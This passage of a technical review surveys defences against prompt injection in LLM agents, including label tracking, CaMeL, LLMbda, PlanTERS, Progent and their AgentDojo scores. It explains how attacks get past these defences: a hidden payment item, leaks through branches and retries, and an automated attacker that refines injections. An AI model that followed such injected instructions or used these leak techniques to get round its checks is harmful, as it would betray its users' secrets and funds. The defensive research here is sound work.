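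In a simulation by Gregory and colleagues, direct links between agents worked best. When all messages pass through a central coordinator, the coordinator picks up every label and spreads it further. With four sensitive calls per task, this layout raised the share of affected calls by about 5 percentage points. Keeping the sensitive tools together in a few agents also helped, but labels still spread wherever one step needed the result of another. Gregory and colleagues conclude that good structure reduces the need for exceptions but can't remove it. The simulation tracked labels for secret data, but labels for untrusted data spread in the same way.

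*APPA* (2026) preserves the main agent's permissions by having a confined child run read the untrusted data. The child can return only an answer in a fixed format. Across 1,320 test runs with this protection, no attack succeeded, and the agent completed 64% to 91% of its tasks. Because the main agent receives only this restricted answer, the approach also can't help when the data contains an open-ended list of things to do.

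### Endorsing the data or approving each call

Someone has to decide whether the agent may act on a list like that. A person can endorse the data before the agent reads it, or approve each action that the policy would otherwise block.

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) compares approving each tool call with endorsing the data, using an email that lists ten to-do items, each requiring a consequential tool call. If the planner opens the email without an endorsement, the planner's context becomes untrusted and the user has to approve all ten calls. If the user endorses the email first, the system relabels it as trusted and the agent can complete the ten items without asking again.

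The single endorsement saves nine interruptions, but a mistake does more harm. If an attacker has hidden an eleventh item in the email that asks for a payment, a user who endorses the email without noticing that item has authorised the payment. With separate approvals, the user would at least see a request to pay a stranger. Endorsement makes sense for a short text that the user can read in full, from a sender whose identity the system has checked. Most users couldn't judge whether a long web page contains an injection.

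Kolluri and colleagues chose not to offer a similar option for secrets. Whether private data should be released depends heavily on the situation, so their system requests approval for each call that would send it.

### PRUDENTIA, an agent that plans to ask less often

Kolluri and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, built PRUDENTIA, an agent based on FIDES. The FIDES planner isn't given the policies that the system enforces, so it sometimes breaks them needlessly. PRUDENTIA includes the policies in its tool descriptions, and its planner tracks the label of its own context. Before opening a variable, the planner is meant to call a planning tool, giving its reason for needing the contents and listing the calls it expects to make afterwards. The planner then chooses whether to request an endorsement. The code that enforces the policy is unchanged, so a poor plan leads to extra requests or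 a failed task but doesn't weaken the checks.

In one test, the user asked for a summary of a day's appointments and for the password-reset link that had arrived by email. The planner had no consequential calls to make after reading the appointment descriptions, so it opened them and finished the task without interrupting the user for an endorsement. The policy allowed this, but it doesn't check replies to the user. The mailbox also held a second email about the password from a dubious address, and an injection in an appointment could have caused the planner to show the user the wrong link.

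Kolluri and colleagues propose two measures of how much an agent relies on people. Let v be the number of times a run needs a person's permission.

- The human-in-the-loop load is the sum of v over all the tasks that the agent completes.
- TCR@k is the share of all tasks that the agent completes with v ≤ k. TCR@0 counts tasks completed with no help, and TCR@∞ allows any number of requests.

The load needs careful reading, because an agent that fails more tasks can have a lower load.

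The comparison covers four agents on AgentDojo. The basic agent asks permission for every consequential call. Basic-IFC, which is the same agent with labels, asks only when a call breaks the policy, as do FIDES and PRUDENTIA. The table gives results for the oldest and newest of the four models tested.

| Model | Agent | Completed with no requests (%) | Completed with any number (%) | Requests in total |
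|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Basic | 28.0 | 72.2 | 59.4 |
| | Basic-IFC | 38.4 | 72.2 | 39.4 |
| | FIDES | 50.3 | 56.3 | 7.8 |
| | PRUDENTIA | 42.5 | 61.4 | 23.8 |
| GPT-5 | Basic | 35.1 | 72.3 | 52.0 |
| | Basic-IFC | 43.4 | 72.3 | 40.4 |
| | FIDES | 57.1 | 78.9 | 41.3 |
| | PRUDENTIA | 72.7 | 80.0 | 7.3 |

With GPT-5, PRUDENTIA made about one request for every eleven tasks it completed, while the basic agent made about three for every four. With GPT-4o, PRUDENTIA completed fewer tasks unaided than FIDES and made three times as many requests. The extra choices evidently help only models that are good enough to use them. The other two models, o3-mini and o4-mini, fell between these extremes. With o4-mini, PRUDENTIA made 19.2 requests, compared with 36.8 for FIDES, but completed slightly fewer tasks. Depending on the model and the kind of task, PRUDENTIA used roughly two to six times as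 many input tokens as FIDES.

The second benchmark, WASP, tests agents that use a web browser on copies of GitLab and Reddit. PRUDENTIA's version hides the text of posts and issues in variables but lets the planner see the site's own buttons and menus. Attacks diverted the basic agent in 15% to 61% of cases, depending on the site and the model, but never diverted PRUDENTIA. PRUDENTIA also made no requests, while the basic agent needed between one and four per task on average. PRUDENTIA completed more tasks in seven of the eight comparisons and the same number in the other.

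But WASP has only two user tasks, posting a comment and upvoting a post, and both are data independent, meaning the planner can complete them without reading a post. The result confirms that hiding untrusted text works well for tasks like these, but it doesn't show that PRUDENTIA can handle a browser task where the next click depends on what a stranger wrote.

### Whether earlier comparisons were fair

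Kolluri and colleagues argue that earlier studies overstated how much these defences limit agents. The studies counted a task as failed if the protected agent needed permission, but compared it with an unprotected agent that could take any action without asking. This set TCR@0 for the protected agent against TCR@∞ for the unprotected one. Many real products ask the user before taking consequential actions. When both agents follow the same permission rule and must work unaided, labels are a clear advantage. With o3-mini, the basic agent completed 24% of tasks without asking, FIDES completed 50% and PRUDENTIA 59%.

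The argument is convincing for products that ask users for approval. It is weaker for the many agents that people run in automatic mode, as on build servers, where users currently face neither interruptions nor blocked tasks. Kolluri and colleagues also acknowledge that approvals catch ordinary mistakes, such as a misread request, which labels can't detect. If a company wants a person to check every payment for such mistakes, using labels would not reduce the number of checks.

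### People who tire of approving, or who are deceived

These experiments had no human participants. Kolluri and colleagues assumed that a person would approve every legitimate request and stop every malicious one, and their claim that no attack succeeds depends on that assumption. Asking users less often should reduce careless approvals, but nobody measured whether users read PRUDENTIA's requests more carefully.

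Attackers can also target the person. Since ordinary code controls when the person is asked, an injection can't suppress a request that the policy requires, but it may influence what the request shows, for example by giving a payment a reassuring description. Kolluri and colleagues leave the design of these requests to future work but suggest displaying the labels and the data's origin, which an attacker can't change. The request should also show the exact recipient and amount from the frozen tool call, without a model's summary.

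Narisetty and colleagues, who work for a company that builds agent security tools, object that endorsement reintroduces a human judgement that attackers can exploit. They call tasks like the calendar request the deepest open problem in the field, because there is no principled account of which ones a system can secure.

Until there is one, a designer can at least limit what each endorsement permits. PRUDENTIA relabels an endorsed email as trusted for every later call. A narrower version would endorse the to-do list only for calendar entries and messages to colleagues, and would still require the user's approval before making a payment.

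## What the proofs guarantee and where information still leaks

Labels, fixed plans and policy checks are ordinary code, so researchers can prove properties of them that nobody can prove of a model. Each proof covers a mathematical description of the agent and a particular kind of observer, so it may guarantee less than a reader expects. The usual standard is noninterference, which requires that nothing an outsider sees depends on secrets. Dongol points out that useful agents break this rule on purpose. For example, a calendar assistant that answers meeting requests with its user's free times gives private data to whoever asks, as the user intended.

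The guarantee for FIDES doesn't cover what an agent reveals through its choices. The LLMbda calculus, a small programming language for agents, guarantees almost full noninterference. Dongol's framework, PlanTERS, requires only that an injection not make the agent reveal anything it wouldn't otherwise reveal.

### What explicit secrecy covers

Costa and colleagues show that their labelled agent loop can enforce a property called explicit secrecy. Suppose a run starts from datastore d₁, and let g be the combined effect of its tool calls on the datastore. Write d₁ =ₗ d₂ if two datastores hold the same public data, whatever their secrets. The run satisfies explicit secrecy if, for every such d₂,

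g(d₁) =ₗ g(d₂).

Repeating the agent's steps with different secrets must produce the same public data. A call that emails a stored salary file to an outsider fails this test, because different salaries produce different emails.

The test keeps the steps fixed, so it can't detect whether a secret determined which steps the agent took. The deletion attack that Shim and colleagues describe therefore passes the test. Deleting a statement has the same effect whether or not the statement is true, but the statements that remain reveal which ones were true.

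FIDES would catch some leaks of this kind, because any argument the planner writes inherits the label of everything in its history. Leaks can still get through when the planner passes variables instead. Suppose it reads a confidential report and uses it to choose which of two public web pages, both held in variables, to post to a channel. Each page keeps its public label, so the permitted-readers policy allows either post, and anyone who can read the channel learns something about the report. FIDES also labels the decision to make a call, so a developer could write a stricter policy that checks that label too.

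Costa and colleagues settled for explicit secrecy because they consider noninterference too restrictive. Enforcing noninterference would essentially bar an agent from calling any tool that may write to a public place once it had called one that may read secrets. An office assistant that had opened one confidential email could never again post in a public channel. They call explicit secrecy a practical trade-off and note the same trade-off in TaintDroid, a system that tracks private data in Android apps.

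Garby and colleagues object that the property is weakest where data can become instructions, because a program can then leak information efficiently through its choices. An honest planner that picks one of eight calls reveals at most three bits about a secret, but a hostile one can make many such choices and so leak much more. The proof also treats the model as a deterministic function, but most products sample its replies at random.

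### A leak through a branch that never runs

Tagged Branch, one of Dongol's test agents, shows the simplest form of the problem. A quarantined model reads private notes and an attacker's email, and the plan sends the attacker a 1 or a 0 depending on the model's answer. Both numbers are public constants, so they pass a check on data tags. An injection can therefore leak information about the notes just by making the answer depend on them. Dongol's tags follow CaMeL's normal mode. CaMeL also has a strict mode, which tags values with the conditions that control them and is meant to close this channel.

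Garby and colleagues found a subtler leak. CaMeL blocks a program that emails an outsider only if a customer's balance is above some threshold, because the secret balance decides whether the call runs. But a program can instead use the balance to change a variable, and CaMeL raises that variable's label only on the branch that actually runs. The following program has the structure they describe:

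```python
tmp = True
rich = True
if balance > threshold:
    tmp = False
if tmp:
    rich = False
if rich:
    send_email("outsider@example.com", "Above the threshold")
```

| Step | Balance above the threshold | Balance not above it |
|---|---|---|
| `if balance > threshold` | The branch runs. `tmp` becomes false and secret. | The branch does not run. `tmp` stays true and public. |
| `if tmp` | The branch does not run. `rich` stays true and public. | The branch runs. `rich` becomes false and stays public. |
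| `if rich` | The program sends the email. | The program sends nothing. |

When the balance is above the threshold, the program skips the assignment to `rich`, which stays true. The value of `rich` therefore depends on the secret balance, but no assignment ran to raise its label, so the final check treats it as public. Fenton described this kind of leak in 1974.

An injected email can't add such code to a CaMeL plan because the planner writes the plan before reading any email. The leak therefore matters most under the stricter threat model, where the planner may be hostile, but an honest planner could also write such code by accident.

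The standard repair is a rule called no-high-upgrade, which stops a program when it is about to change a public variable inside a branch that depends on a secret. Here the program would stop at `tmp = False` when the balance is above the threshold, and finish normally otherwise. The outsider gets no email in either case, but somebody who can tell that the program stopped still learns one bit. Most guarantees of this kind are termination-insensitive, meaning they don't rule out this leak.

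Garby and colleagues also found that CaMeL's interpreter treated an untrusted value as trusted once it was inserted into a string literal. They argue that such mistakes are hard to find when the only full statement of the rules is the Python code that implements them.

### Why retries turn one bit into many

Leaking one bit is usually tolerable if the program runs once. But CaMeL's interpreter runs inside an ordinary Python loop that requests a new program when an attempt fails, and the loop doesn't track labels. A secret can affect whether the policy blocks an attempt, and that result can affect the next program.

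Suppose each attempt ends in a policy refusal if a secret number is above some value, and in an ordinary error if it isn't. The loop tries again either way, and whoever controls the next program can choose a new value to test. Each attempt can halve the remaining range, so n attempts can distinguish up to 2ⁿ numbers, and 17 are enough to find a balance between 0 and 100,000 in whole pounds. Each attempt leaks at most one bit, but the total grows because the loop carries each outcome forward as if it were public.

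In principle, the outcome of an attempt should carry the labels of all the data that could have caused it, and the next attempt should inherit them. But then one failure after reading a stranger's email would make every later program untrusted. CaMeL instead starts each attempt with clean labels and censors the error messages. This reduces the leak but gives no formal guarantee.

Garby and colleagues avoid the problem by having their agent test its program on invented data. The agent runs the program on a mock bank account, where payments have no effect, and fixes any errors it finds. It then writes the final version, which runs only once on the real account, so real data can't influence the retries and no retry can repeat a payment. But the agent can't recover from an error that only the real data causes. Where a system must retry on real data, a designer can limit the number of attempts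 and report every failure in the same way. The loop then leaks little more than the number of attempts.

### Noninterference for agents that write code

The LLMbda calculus extends the lambda calculus, a minimal language built from functions, with conversations between a program and a model. Every value carries a label, and so does the conversation. Four constructs do most of the work:

- `@` sends a prompt and returns the model's reply. If the reply is code, the code runs under the label of the whole conversation that produced it.
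- `fork` makes a temporary copy of the conversation, evaluates an expression in it and then discards the copy. The program keeps the labelled result, and the original conversation doesn't change.
- `clear` empties the current conversation.
- `endorse` changes a value's integrity label, for example from untrusted to trusted, and leaves its confidentiality label alone.

A programmer can build a quarantined model from the first three:

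```
fork (let _ = clear in @prompt)
```

The untrusted text stays out of the main conversation, and an LLMbda program can use this separation only where a task needs it.

Garby and colleagues illustrate `endorse` with an agent that sorts incoming mail. A quarantined model assigns a stranger's email to a category, which the agent uses as the subject of its reply. Because the mail function accepts only trusted subjects, the program checks the category against a short list before endorsing it. The stranger can influence which category appears but can't write the subject. FIDES can make a similar exception automatically for short answers. Garby and colleagues argue that with an automatic exception, nobody reviewing a run can distinguish an intended release from a leak, while every `endorse` is visible in the code.

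The no-high-upgrade rule also has to cover the conversation, since a conversation with a model can store information as a variable does. In one example, a program tells the model that x is false, sends "Set x = true" only if a secret is true, and then asks for x. The answer would reveal the secret. LLMbda stops the program when it tries to send the second message.

Sampled replies make the guarantee harder to define, because one input can lead to many outputs. Choose an observer and two inputs that look the same to that observer. Let μ(q) be the probability that the first input leads to a finished run with visible result q, and ν(q) the same for the second. Each set of probabilities may add up to less than 1, because some runs never finish. Termination-insensitive probabilistic noninterference requires a third set of probabilities, ω, that adds up to at most 1 and satisfies, for every q,

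μ(q) ≤ ω(q) and ν(q) ≤ ω(q).

Hidden data may therefore affect how often the program fails to finish, but any other difference in its behavior on the two inputs must be small enough for the unfinished runs to account for. The table shows an invented example of a program that prints yes or no.

| Outcome | Secret A | Secret B | Secret C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| No | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
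| Does not finish | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

For A and B, the larger probability is 0.5 in each of the first two rows. These add up to 1, so a suitable ω exists. For A and C, the larger probabilities are 0.5 and 0.7, which add up to 1.2, so the program would fail the definition. The statistical distance between two permitted sets of results is at most the average of their chances of not finishing, which is 0.15 for A and B. If the program always finishes, the results must have identical probabilities. Under CaMeL's rules, the `rich` program fails the definition by a wide margin, because it always finishes, but it sends the email for some balances and never for others.

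Garby and colleagues prove that every LLMbda program without `endorse` meets this definition for every observer, including programs that ask a model for code and run it. The proof doesn't depend on how the model behaves. It also covers integrity, where the hidden data is whatever an attacker wrote, so the hostile email in the earlier meeting-reminder example can't affect the subject or body.

The proof compares each program with a simplified version that replaces every computation on hidden data with an empty placeholder. The simplified version behaves the same on both inputs because it never uses the data that differs. It is also at least as likely as the original to reach each visible result, so its probabilities can serve as ω.

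For programs that use `endorse`, a second theorem still guarantees protection for secrets, whatever the attacker writes or the program endorses. Integrity then depends on the program endorsing only data that is safe to trust. This matters in practice because the agent's model may write `endorse` into its own code, and the only two attacks that succeeded in a benchmark run used endorsed text from a file.

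Lean, a programming language that can also check proofs, has verified all of this. The interpreter that calls the model is also written in Lean, and a third theorem shows that it behaves as the mathematics describes, which removes the usual gap between a proof and a separately written program. The main remaining gap is at the tools, because the theorems assume that all data sources are inside the program.

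### Comparing an agent with one that ignores injections

The calendar assistant violates both explicit secrecy and noninterference unless someone writes a policy that permits the disclosure. Dongol avoids writing a policy for each task by using the task itself as the standard. PlanTERS compares the real agent with a reference agent that has the same plan, monitor and memory, but a model that never follows instructions in untrusted data.

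Say that an agent leaks a pair of secrets (s₁, s₂) if there is some attacker input for which the two secrets make the agent look different to the attacker. The real agent is relatively secure if

leaks(real agent) ⊆ leaks(reference agent).

An injection must not let an attacker distinguish secrets that nobody could distinguish by using the agent normally.

In the example Meeting Reply, a user lets an agent send the user's calendar to anyone who requests a meeting. An attacker's email contains the instruction "send your calendar" but no meeting request, and the model obeys. The agent passes because the attacker could have obtained the calendar by asking for a meeting. In Reset Code, the agent also has access to a private reset code, and the injection makes it add the code to the reply. No ordinary email would have revealed the code, so the agent fails.

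| Agent under attack | Explicit secrecy | Noninterference | Relative security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting Reply | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Reset Code | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Tagged Branch | Passes | Fails | Fails |

Relative security can accept an agent that leaks more than its task allows, because the reference agent may receive a different attacker input for each pair of secrets. Suppose a task lets an outsider guess a secret number and answers "right" or "wrong". An agent that sends the whole number after an injection would still pass, since the outsider could distinguish any two numbers by guessing one of them. Dongol also defines a stricter, uniform version that rejects this agent.

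A plan that discloses too much will also pass, because the reference agent discloses the same information. But Dongol proves that if the reference agent discloses at most the calendar, for example, then so does any relatively secure agent with the same plan. A reviewer can therefore examine what the plan discloses when the model behaves well, and rely on the theorem to limit what it discloses under attack.

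Dongol produced about 31,600 lines of Isabelle with help from Claude Code. Isabelle checked every proof, but people still had to check that the definitions describe real agents. PlanTERS doesn't cover agents whose model chooses each call as it goes, since they have no fixed plan to compare with. It also excludes tools whose answers depend on the request, such as a search engine that the attacker runs.

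### Revoking permissions before the first untrusted read

Dongol's main positive result concerns a fence, a monitor that revokes every tool an injection could call as soon as the agent reads untrusted data. The fence theorem states that any plan run behind a fence is relatively secure, in the stricter uniform sense too, if nothing restores the revoked tools. It holds whatever text the model treats as an instruction, under these conditions:

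- Each injection causes a single tool call, to one of the revoked tools.
- The model's decision about when to obey doesn't depend on secrets or on the monitor's answers, although the arguments of the injected call may contain secrets.
- Every call and every untrusted read passes through the monitor, and the attacker can't see refusals.

If the monitor blocks an injected call, the real agent gains no advantage over the reference agent, and both then continue with the same plan.

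The position of the fence matters. Dongol tests plans that call a tool named Lock, which blocks sending for the rest of the run.

| Order of steps | What an injection can send before the lock |
|---|---|
| Read email, read secret, lock | The secret, and anything in memory |
| Read email, lock, read secret | Private data that the agent remembers from earlier sessions |
| Lock, then read email | Nothing |

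The model may obey an injection at any moment after reading it, and the agent's memory may already hold private data, so locking just before the agent reads a secret can be too late. Only the third order is secure against every injection that triggers a single call.

A fence can also block the user's own task. In the Project X example, the agent would lose its mail tool when it opened the stranger's email, and the manager would never get the summary. Relative security doesn't detect this, because the reference agent fails too. A monitor that refuses every call would also pass, so a designer has to test task completion separately. In another of Dongol's models, each recipient has a separate mail tool and the fence leaves only the one the task needs. For Project X, that would be a tool that can email only the manager.

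An agent that runs in a loop eventually needs its tools back. In one example that fails, starting a new daily report restores the send tool while yesterday's hostile email is still in the model's context. Restoring tools only at the start of a fresh session is secure, provided the session really is fresh and the model can't go on obeying injections forever. Dongol models the attack on ChatGPT's memory described earlier, in which each new session loaded the attacker's instruction from memory and still had permission to fetch images. Treating the memory load as an untrusted read fixes this, because it closes the fence.

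The theorem's other conditions can also fail. If an injection can run a whole program instead of a single call, it can copy a secret into a variable that the plan later sends. The fence doesn't stop this leak because the plan itself makes the call. A sandbox that discards the injected program's changes prevents the leak if the fence also covers reads. Visible refusals can also leak information. If a private setting determines whether the agent may use an internal tool, the error message can reveal that setting when the monitor blocks the call.

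The theorem also assumes an observer who sees the content and order of the agent's messages, and it compares only runs in which the same number of messages reaches the attacker between reads. The `rich` program sends one email or none, so this comparison would miss its leak. PlanTERS has a second kind of observer who also sees the step at which each message leaves. This observer could detect the leak if both runs took the same number of steps.

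### Approving a tool or an exact call

An approval lets an agent use a tool after reading untrusted data. Dongol considers an agent that repeatedly reads an email, gets its user's approval for a reply and sends the reply. The agent's memory also holds private data that the plan never sends.

In the weaker design, the approval permits the next use of the send tool with any arguments. Suppose the attacker's email contains a request for the private data, and the model follows it after the user has approved the reply but before the plan sends it. The monitor allows the injected call, which sends the data to the attacker and uses up the approval, so the monitor then blocks the user's reply. A limit on the number of messages fails in the same way if an injection can trigger the first call.

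In the stronger design, the user approves the exact arguments, and the monitor allows only a call that matches them. An injected call can then only send the approved reply early. Dongol proves that the attacker receives exactly the replies that the user approved if the injections only try to send messages and the model eventually stops following them.

An attacker who can observe timing can still learn whether the private data is identical to the approved reply. If it is, the injected call goes through and the reply leaves one step early. Otherwise, the monitor blocks the call and the reply leaves on schedule. For most office tasks, this risk is negligible compared with that of sending the data itself.

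### Harms outside the guarantees

Proofs about labels assume that the labels are correct, and LLMbda treats unlabelled values as public and trusted by default. Dongol notes that a calendar isn't a trusted source if it accepts invitations from outsiders.

The proofs mostly don't cover timing either. Costa and colleagues exclude the timing and length of network packets. Dongol's second observer counts steps rather than seconds, so a secret that makes one step slower could still leak. Sending replies at fixed intervals would hide some timing differences but make the agent slower.

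The planner can also make mistakes without any attack. If it misreads a request and sends the summary to the wrong colleague, the reference agent does the same, so relative security still holds. LLMbda's checks can stop a call to a forbidden recipient, but not a call to a permitted recipient the user didn't mean.

Some injections do harm without revealing anything, for example by deleting files. Explicit secrecy and relative security cover only secrets, so they don't rule out these attacks. FIDES's trusted-context policy and LLMbda's integrity labels address them, and matter more than any secrecy theorem for an agent that can delete data or move money. But they can't ensure that the agent finishes its work, because termination-insensitive guarantees allow untrusted data to affect whether a program finishes. A stranger's email may still prevent the manager from getting the summary.

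Misleading text is harder to deal with, because labels can show where a reply's text came from but not whether it is true. If a prompt injection in an email makes the agent's summary describe a forged invoice as overdue, the user may pay the invoice themselves, even though the agent made no forbidden call.

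## What tests show about tasks completed, costs and attacks stopped

Researchers measure how many tasks a protected agent completes and what it costs to run, because no proof can show either. Most published figures come from *AgentDojo* (2024), a benchmark by Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues. Its original version has 97 user tasks, such as paying a bill or changing the user's address, and 629 security cases, each combining a user task with an attacker's goal. Later versions have more than 900 security cases.

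### How AgentDojo scores an agent

Each of the four simulated settings (office, banking, travel and Slack) has designated places where a stranger could plausibly write, such as the body of an email. The benchmark inserts the injection there among realistic text. When the agent has finished, ordinary code checks the simulated world, for example to see whether money has moved. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, point out that this avoids relying on a language model's judgement. The benchmark also gives each of the attacker's goals to the agent as an ordinary request, to check that the agent can achieve it.

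Studies usually report three percentages. Utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when nobody attacks it, and utility under attack is the same share when injections are present. The attack success rate is the share of security cases in which the attacker achieves their goal.

The automatic checks make mistakes. When Costa and colleagues inspected the attacks scored as successful by hand, they found some that the policy had blocked and others that only changed the wording of an answer. Utility scores can also be too high. An agent can pass some tasks by doing nothing, because the correct response is to stop when information is missing. A planner that could not read any untrusted data was still scored as completing some tasks that depended on it, partly by guessing.

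A low attack success rate can also come from the model rather than the defence. AgentDojo's standard attack presents the attacker's request as an important message. It worked 0.3% of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5 with no defence, so any defence added to that model would appear to stop nearly all of these attacks.

### What four systems scored

The table combines results from four studies. CaMeL's designers produced the first result in 2025. Garby and colleagues later reran CaMeL on the banking tasks, alongside RANDORI, an agent they wrote in the LLMbda calculus. Costa and colleagues compared FIDES with a basic agent, and Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent.

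| System | Year and model | Tasks | Policy checks | Tasks completed (%) | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected agent | 2025, o3 | All, under attack | None | 84 | Not given |
| CaMeL | 2025, o3 | All, under attack | On | 77 | None within its threat model |
| CaMeL | 2026, GPT-5.2 | Banking | Off | 66.7 | 1 of 240 |
| CaMeL | 2026, GPT-5.2 | Banking | On | 37.5 | 0 of 231 |
| RANDORI | 2026, GPT-5.2 | Banking | On | 75.0 | 2 of 432 |
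| Basic agent | 2025, GPT-4o | All | Off | 84.3 | 152 |
| Basic agent | 2025, GPT-4o | All | On | 41.9 | 0 |
| FIDES | 2025, GPT-4o | All | Off | 60.6 | 21 |
| FIDES | 2025, GPT-4o | All | On | 50.0 | 0 |
| Unprotected agent | 2026, Qwen2.5-7B | 24 tasks, under attack | None | 45.2 | 25.8% |
| Progent | 2026, Qwen2.5-7B | 24 tasks, under attack | On | 27.1 | 4.2% |

In the first comparison, CaMeL's task completion rate is seven percentage points lower, and it uses 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens. The results are much less favourable in the banking rerun, where turning on the policy checks cut completed tasks from 66.7% to 37.5% with GPT-5.2 and from 70.8% to 37.5% with MiMo-v2.5. Banking is hard for any design that separates planning from reading, because so many of its tasks are data dependent.

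With the checks off, only one attack in 240 succeeded against CaMeL with GPT-5.2. Garby and colleagues explain why the benchmark makes the checks seem to have large drawbacks and little benefit. They sorted the 144 pairs of banking task and attack into two groups. In 97 pairs, the attack needs a tool call or file read that the plan for the user's task would never contain, such as a payment when the user asked for a summary of recent transactions. Writing the plan before reading any data generally defeats these attacks, so only the other 47 pairs test the policies.

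Attacks succeeded against RANDORI in two of 1,296 attacked runs across three models. Both successes involved the same combination of task and attack. The user asks the agent to read a text file and make the payment it specifies, but the attacker has replaced the file's contents with a malicious payment request. The agent had no way to detect that the request was false. Removing the agent's right to endorse data blocked the attack, but with the Qwen3.7-plus model it also reduced completed tasks from 75% to 62.5%.

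RANDORI's lead over CaMeL is uncertain, partly because RANDORI enforces only a subset of CaMeL's policies and its planner may endorse data where CaMeL would refuse the call. The comparison also covers only 16 banking tasks. Garby and colleagues give a margin of error of about 19 percentage points for RANDORI's 75% and about 27 for CaMeL's 37.5%, so the two ranges overlap.

FIDES completed 8 percentage points more tasks with GPT-4o than a basic agent that obeys the same policies, and 16 points more with o1, a reasoning model. On travel tasks with GPT-4o, however, FIDES completed only 41%, compared with 73% for the basic agent. The policies allow many travel tools to run even after the agent has read untrusted data, so hiding that data made the tasks harder without making any more tool calls possible.

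Costa and colleagues also report that FIDES with o1 loses only 6.3% of utility when the checks are off. With GPT-4o the loss was 23.7 percentage points, because the model often mixed up variable names or failed to use the quarantined model. Replacing an unprotected GPT-4o agent with FIDES and its checks would have reduced utility by about 34 points in total. Kolluri and colleagues would call this last comparison unfair, since the unprotected agent never has to ask for permission.

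These numbers can't be used to rank the four systems, because they come from different models, tasks and policies, and only some of them count tasks completed under attack. Comparisons are trustworthy only within one study, where nothing but the defence changes. FIDES also had an advantage that a real deployment would lack, because Costa and colleagues labelled a field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it, so their labels matched the attacks exactly.

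### Why fixed attacks flatter a defence

AgentDojo's standard injections are public and use the same wording against every defence. A filter can score well by recognising that wording, and a model can score well because its developer trained it on similar text.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports the attacks that broke the twelve defences mentioned at the start. All twelve worked inside the model, its prompts or its filters. Spotlighting, for example, marks untrusted text so that the model can recognise it, and another defence repeats the user's request after the data. Attacks designed for these two succeeded more than 95% of the time. Automated attacks succeeded 96% of the time against Meta SecAlign, a model trained to ignore injected instructions, and human attackers succeeded every time. Some of the automated attacks used the model's internal weights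 and a great deal of computing power, which few real attackers would have.

A much weaker attacker can still do well. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, built an automatic attacker that cannot see inside the agent and doesn't know which defence it uses. It learns only how often an injection works:

1. It starts with known injections and ranks them by how many user tasks each one hijacks.
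2. A language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, studies the ranking and guesses what kind of defence is active.
3. The same model writes a new injection, either by revising a successful one or by trying another style.
4. The program tests the new injection on the protected agent and adds the result to the ranking. It repeats the last three steps six times for each target.

With GPT-4o-mini as the agent's model, this raised attack success from 0% to 28% against PIGuard, a filter that had blocked every standard attack, and from 12.6% to 33.4% against DataFilter, another filter. Attacks succeeded much less often against defences that restrict the agent's actions. The rate was 7.7% against Progent and 6.4% against DRIFT, which plans its tool calls in advance but uses a model to judge exceptions. Ma and colleagues found CaMeL the most effective of the ten defences overall, but it also reduced task completion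 the most on four of the five models. Rewording an injection does not help against a check based only on where a value came from.

An attack's success also depends on how much the user leaves open. Ma and colleagues divided the tasks into those where the request states everything, those where the agent must look up a detail such as an amount, and those where the data determines the action, as with a to-do list on a web page. Against PIGuard, the adaptive attack succeeded in 17.3% of cases of the first kind and 54.2% of the last, where an injection can succeed while looking like ordinary data. Progent, DRIFT and ROPE, a defence that some of the same researchers built to track where values came from, kept the rate at or below 11% for every kind of task. But Progent and DRIFT often did so by allowing only tools that read data, which would prevent the agent from doing much of what a to-do list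 asks.

An attacker could do at least as well as these results show, because the attacker tested here had to guess at the defence, while the usual threat model assumes that attackers know it. Earlier work in image recognition also suggests caution. Ma and colleagues recall that in 2020 researchers broke thirteen defences whose designers had already tried adaptive attacks on them.

### An independent test of Progent

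Narisetty and colleagues ran a defence-aware test of Progent in June 2026. They used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, both as the agent and to write Progent's policies. The test covered the first eight user tasks in banking, Slack and the office workspace, each paired with every attack for that setting. They left out travel because the model got stuck in very long loops. They ran the study three times.

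The adaptive attack targeted the one part of Progent that depends on a model. The injection described the harmful action as a routine, already authorised step, to try to get the policy-writing model to add the necessary tool to the permitted list. Each table cell gives percentages for no defence, then Progent under the standard attack, then Progent under the adaptive attack.

| Setting | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed under attack |
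|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0 → 1.9 → 3.7 | 31.9 → 31.9 → 31.0 |
| Slack | 58.3 → 10.8 → 4.2 | 47.5 → 20.8 → 19.2 |
| Workspace | 0.0 → 0.0 → 0.0 | 56.3 → 28.5 → 27.1 |
| Average | 25.8 → 4.2 → 2.6 | 45.2 → 27.1 → 25.8 |

Progent reduced successful attacks about sixfold, and the adaptive attack did worse overall than the standard one. Narisetty and colleagues think the reassuring tone meant to fool the policy model also made the agent less likely to follow the injected instructions. The averages are based on few successful attacks. In 216 banking runs, the adaptive attack succeeded 8 times and the standard attack 4 times. In 120 Slack runs, the adaptive attack succeeded 5 times and the standard attack 13 times. The workspace tasks did not test Progent's protection, because the small model ignored every injection there even without a defence.

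With Progent, the agent completed about 40% fewer tasks. It also made roughly 15 times as many model calls per task, because writing and updating policies takes extra calls. Part of the drop in completed tasks probably comes from having such a small model write the policies. In the AutoDojo tests, which used more capable models, Progent reduced task completion by at most 7 percentage points.

The study is good evidence that Progent still offers some protection against attacks designed for it. Progent's designers had found the same with GPT-4o, where their own adaptive attacks succeeded about 0.5% to 4.2% of the time. The study is weak evidence about determined attackers, because it covers one small model and one attack template, and Narisetty and colleagues work for a company that sells this kind of protection. They acknowledge that they did not test attacks that use only tools the policy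 already allows. The earlier example, in which a hostile email narrows `send_email` to the attacker's address, is such an attack.

### Results on harder tasks

AgentDojo's tasks are short, averaging about three and a half steps. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue in *AgentDyn* that the tasks also favour defences that fix a plan in advance. They count only 6 of the 97 tasks as requiring the agent to change its plan as it works. Costa and colleagues, using a different definition, classed about 20 as data dependent. AgentDojo also contains few helpful instructions from third parties, so an agent whose defence ignores every instruction it finds still completes nearly as many tasks.

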